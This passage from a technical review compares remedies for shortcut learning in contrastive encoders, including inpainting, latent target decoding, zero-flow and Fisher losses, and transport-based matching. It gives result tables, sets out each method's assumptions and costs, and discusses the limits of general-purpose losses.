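| MoCo | 71.1 | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| MoCo with inpainting | 71.0 | 65.9 | 64.1 |

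Inpainting recovers about half of what MoCo loses when training doesn't include colour changes, but adds nothing when it does. It can therefore partly help a designer who doesn't know what the shortcut is, but recolouring the images works better if the designer already knows that colour is the problem.

Inpainting does not remove the shortcut. The background in the digit experiment remained almost as readable as before, as expected when the decoder has to redraw it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may keep irrelevant information. The squared error also gives each pixel the same weight, whatever it shows. A knife that covers 400 pixels of a 50,000-pixel kitchen scene takes up less than 1 per cent of the image, so an encoder can lose the knife with little increase in the error.

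### Tests with numbered captions

A reconstruction objective can use captions instead of pixels. In latent target decoding, a decoder takes the caption's embedding and predicts the embedding that Sentence-BERT, a separate text encoder, gives the same caption. The caption encoder then has to keep the information that Sentence-BERT represents. Engineers can add the prediction error to the InfoNCE loss or require the error to stay below a fixed bound.

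This method assumes that Sentence-BERT represents the information that matters. The text encoders that Blair and colleagues tested placed opposing opinions close together, and an encoder that does this would be a poor target for representing stance. The method also puts no direct requirement on the picture encoder, which benefits only if matching the richer caption embeddings makes it represent more of the picture.

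Bleeker and colleagues tested latent target decoding and implicit feature modification on their pictures and captions with matching numbers. The table gives retrieval scores out of 600 on test data without numbers, averaged over three runs. Each arrow goes from the score with ordinary InfoNCE to the score with the remedy. The starting scores differ slightly because each comparison used separately trained InfoNCE models.

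| Model and data | Latent target decoding | Implicit feature modification | Trained without numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 436.2 → 463.6 | 436.7 → 495.2 | 543.5 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 149.4 → 223.4 | 159.4 → 235.5 | 447.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 3.4 → 274.6 | 2.9 → 3.2 | 409.0 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 0.7 → 71.3 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 363.8 |

Neither remedy fully restores the performance that models reach when trained without numbers. For CLIP, latent target decoding recovers about a quarter of the lost performance on both Flickr30k and MS-COCO, and implicit feature modification recovers 55 per cent on Flickr30k and 26 per cent on MS-COCO. For VSE++, which starts from random weights, latent target decoding recovers two thirds on Flickr30k and a fifth on MS-COCO, while implicit feature modification has no effect.

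The failure with VSE++ fits the formula, because each picture has its own number and so practically no negative shares the anchor's. Counting the negatives several times therefore makes little difference. CLIP may benefit because it already represents the content of pictures and only has to keep using it. Bleeker and colleagues did not test either explanation.

VSE++ did best with a much tighter bound on the reconstruction error when the training data contained numbers than when it didn't. On MS-COCO, the best bound with numbers was the tightest one tested, so an even tighter one might have helped more. Without numbers, latent target decoding raised VSE++'s scores by 7 to 11 points and left CLIP's unchanged. Implicit feature modification slightly lowered VSE++'s scores.

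### Zero-flow encoders and watermarks

Wang and colleagues proposed a loss in 2026 that tests whether an embedding retains everything one view reveals about the other. It uses the expected difference between two independent samples when their average is known. Suppose X and X′ are independent samples of a pixel that is either dark (0) or bright (1). If their average is 0.5, one must be dark and the other bright. If both samples come from the same distribution, either is equally likely to be the bright one, so the expected difference X′ − X is zero. If X is bright 20 per cent of the time and X′ 80 per cent, the expected difference is 0.88. Wang and colleagues proved more generally that, under a technical condition, the expected difference is zero for every average only if the two distributions are the same.

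The method applies this to an encoder by comparing two distributions of the first view, one given the whole second view and the other given only the second view's embedding. If they are equal, the embedding has lost nothing that helps to predict the first view. An extra network takes points on the line between two samples, X and X′, one from each distribution, and learns to predict X′ − X. The encoder is trained to make these predictions zero near the midpoint. The embedding can't copy the second view because it is much smaller than an image.

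In the watermark experiment, each 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 photograph had its own random 10 by 10 pixel patch in the corner. SimCLR's loss very quickly fell almost to zero with the patches, but fell much more slowly without them. The zero-flow loss followed nearly the same course with and without them. This shows that the patch did not satisfy the new loss, but we cannot tell from a loss curve what the encoder learned instead.

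Linear probes on other datasets give better evidence. In these tests, the patches covered a ninth of each image. The table shows percentage accuracy, with the clean figures calculated from the changes Wang and colleagues report.

| Encoder | STL-10, clean | STL-10, watermarked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.2 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 0.1 |
| Zero-flow | 49.8 | 52.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
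| Masked autoencoder | 55.5 | 56.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

SimCLR's accuracy falls to chance, while the zero-flow encoder and the masked autoencoder hardly change. But on clean photographs SimCLR is far more accurate than the zero-flow encoder, by 20 points on STL-10, so choosing the zero-flow encoder makes sense only if you suspect a very strong shortcut. The masked autoencoder, which also fills in hidden patches, is as robust as the zero-flow encoder and more accurate in every column, although its architecture is different.

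The zero-flow encoder also keeps the watermark. Images reconstructed from its embeddings show both the watermark and the rest of the scene, while images reconstructed from SimCLR's embeddings show only the watermark. The loss requires the encoder to keep the watermark because the watermark in one view helps predict the watermark in the other. Wang and colleagues mention other limits: the extra network adds computation to training, the method doesn't apply directly to discrete data such as text, and the loss enforces the zero condition only at points that occur in training.

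### Fisher contrastive learning

Wu and colleagues replaced InfoNCE with a criterion from classical statistics. They treat each photograph as a class with two members, its two augmented views. One matrix, Σ_W, measures how far the embeddings vary within these classes, and another, Σ_B, measures how far they vary between them. The loss is:

L = −log tr( (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Σ_B )

Here tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes the inverse possible. If each feature has its own axis in the embedding, the trace is the sum of b/(w + λ) over all features, where b is a feature's variation between photographs and w is its variation between views.

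Suppose λ is 0.1, the room has b = 1 and w = 0, and the action has b = 1 and w = 0.1. The room contributes 10 to the score and the action contributes 5. An encoder that represents only the room can raise its score from 10 to 15 by also representing the action, even if the room already identifies every positive. In that case, the same change would barely improve the InfoNCE loss.

Encoding the room still raises the score twice as much as encoding the action, because the room changes less between views. If the embedding had space for only one of them, the loss would favour the room. Wu and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover features from the best encoder, but their proof covers only the features most stable across views. The theorem also requires the encoder's outputs to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which the loss does not enforce. Without this requirement, an encoder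 can raise its score just by stretching its embeddings.

Their blood-cell test was for acute promyelocytic leukaemia, which can cause fatal bleeding but responds well to early treatment. The encoders trained first on 10,298 unlabelled images and then on labelled cells from 82 patients. The Fisher encoder correctly classified 18 of the 24 new patients, two more than SimCLR and one more than the best of the other methods. Its AUC was 0.826, against 0.715 for SimCLR and 0.799 for the next best.

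This result is weak evidence that the new loss reduces feature suppression, because the study had so few patients and the images had no known shortcut. The Fisher encoder also used Adam, while the other pretraining methods did not. The better diagnosis might equally come from embeddings arranged in a way that is easier to adapt with few labels.

### Contrastive learning as transport

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem*, describe a batch as a table of match weights, with a row for each anchor and a column for each candidate. Ideally, all the weight lies on the diagonal, where the true pairs are. InfoNCE scales each row to add up to 1 and then penalises the distance from this ideal. They draw on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to propose scaling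 the rows and columns in turn, or replacing the fixed totals with penalties. The version with penalties raised accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet from 73.0 to 74.1 per cent.

Chen and colleagues offer little evidence about shortcuts. They remark that spreading embeddings evenly can encourage shortcuts and that the version with penalties appears to avoid some of them, but their main experiments include no known shortcut. In a more relevant experiment, on a collection of photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, they changed the ideal table to give some weight to pairs in the same style. Increasing this weight raised the accuracy of a linear readout of style from 72.1 to 95.2 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the objects. The designer can thus make the loss emphasise a context feature if someone has labelled it.

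### What the remedies assume and cost

None of these remedies requires the designer to name the shortcut, but each works only if the target concept has some other advantage.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Added cost in training | Shortcuts in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit feature modification | Some negatives share the shortcut's value | Almost none | Planted colours and numbers |
| Inpainting | The target concept affects enough pixels | A decoder | Planted backgrounds; natural colour and face attributes |
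| Latent target decoding | Another text encoder represents the target concept | A decoder and the other encoder's embeddings | Planted numbers |
| Zero-flow loss | The target concept helps to predict the other view | A network to predict differences | Planted watermarks and colours |
| Fisher loss | The target concept is stable across views | A matrix calculation, cheap for small embeddings | Simulated noise; none identified in blood cells |
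| Transport with penalties | Relaxed matching discourages shortcuts | None; slightly cheaper in one comparison | None identified |

Inpainting has the strongest evidence on natural images, because removing the colour augmentations causes harm that inpainting partly reverses, and both effects appear in the same photographs. For the other methods, almost all the evidence of reduced shortcut learning comes from planted features, which are cleaner than a real background and usually independent of the content.

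Most of the tests also rely on trained classifiers, so they don't show whether the shortcut still determines the distances between embeddings. Bleeker and colleagues' retrieval scores are the main exception, and they showed only partial recovery.

Every remedy has a strength to set, such as ε, λ or the weight of the reconstruction error. If engineers choose that strength by accuracy on a random split of the training data, they may pick a setting that preserves the shortcut. A method that needs no knowledge of the shortcut during training may therefore still need test data on which the shortcut fails.

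### Why the loss cannot know what the designer meant

Suppose two people train encoders on the same recordings of a robot carrying cups, with the same positives and negatives. One wants the encoder to show whether the cup stayed upright, and the other wants it to show which shelf each motion started from. A loss computed only from the recordings and the pairs is identical for both people, so it cannot make the encoder discard information about the shelf for the first person and keep it for the second.

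Robinson and colleagues' theorem describes a case where encoders that represent different features do equally well under InfoNCE. By contrast, inpainting favours features that affect many pixels, and the Fisher loss favours those that stay the same between views. These may happen to be the features a designer wants, but how many pixels a feature affects and how stable it is don't determine whether it is relevant to the designer's task. On FairFace, for example, age, gender and ethnicity are each the target concept for one classifier and context for the other two.

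At best, a general-purpose loss gives both people an encoder that keeps information about both the shelf and the cup. This improves on an encoder that keeps only the shelf, because a few labels are then enough to train a classifier for either. But it isn't enough for the cup's owner if the robot measures its success by distances between embeddings, because the shelf could still dominate those distances. Reducing the shelf's weight requires someone to specify that it doesn't matter, through pairs, labels, an augmentation or a choice of what to reconstruct.
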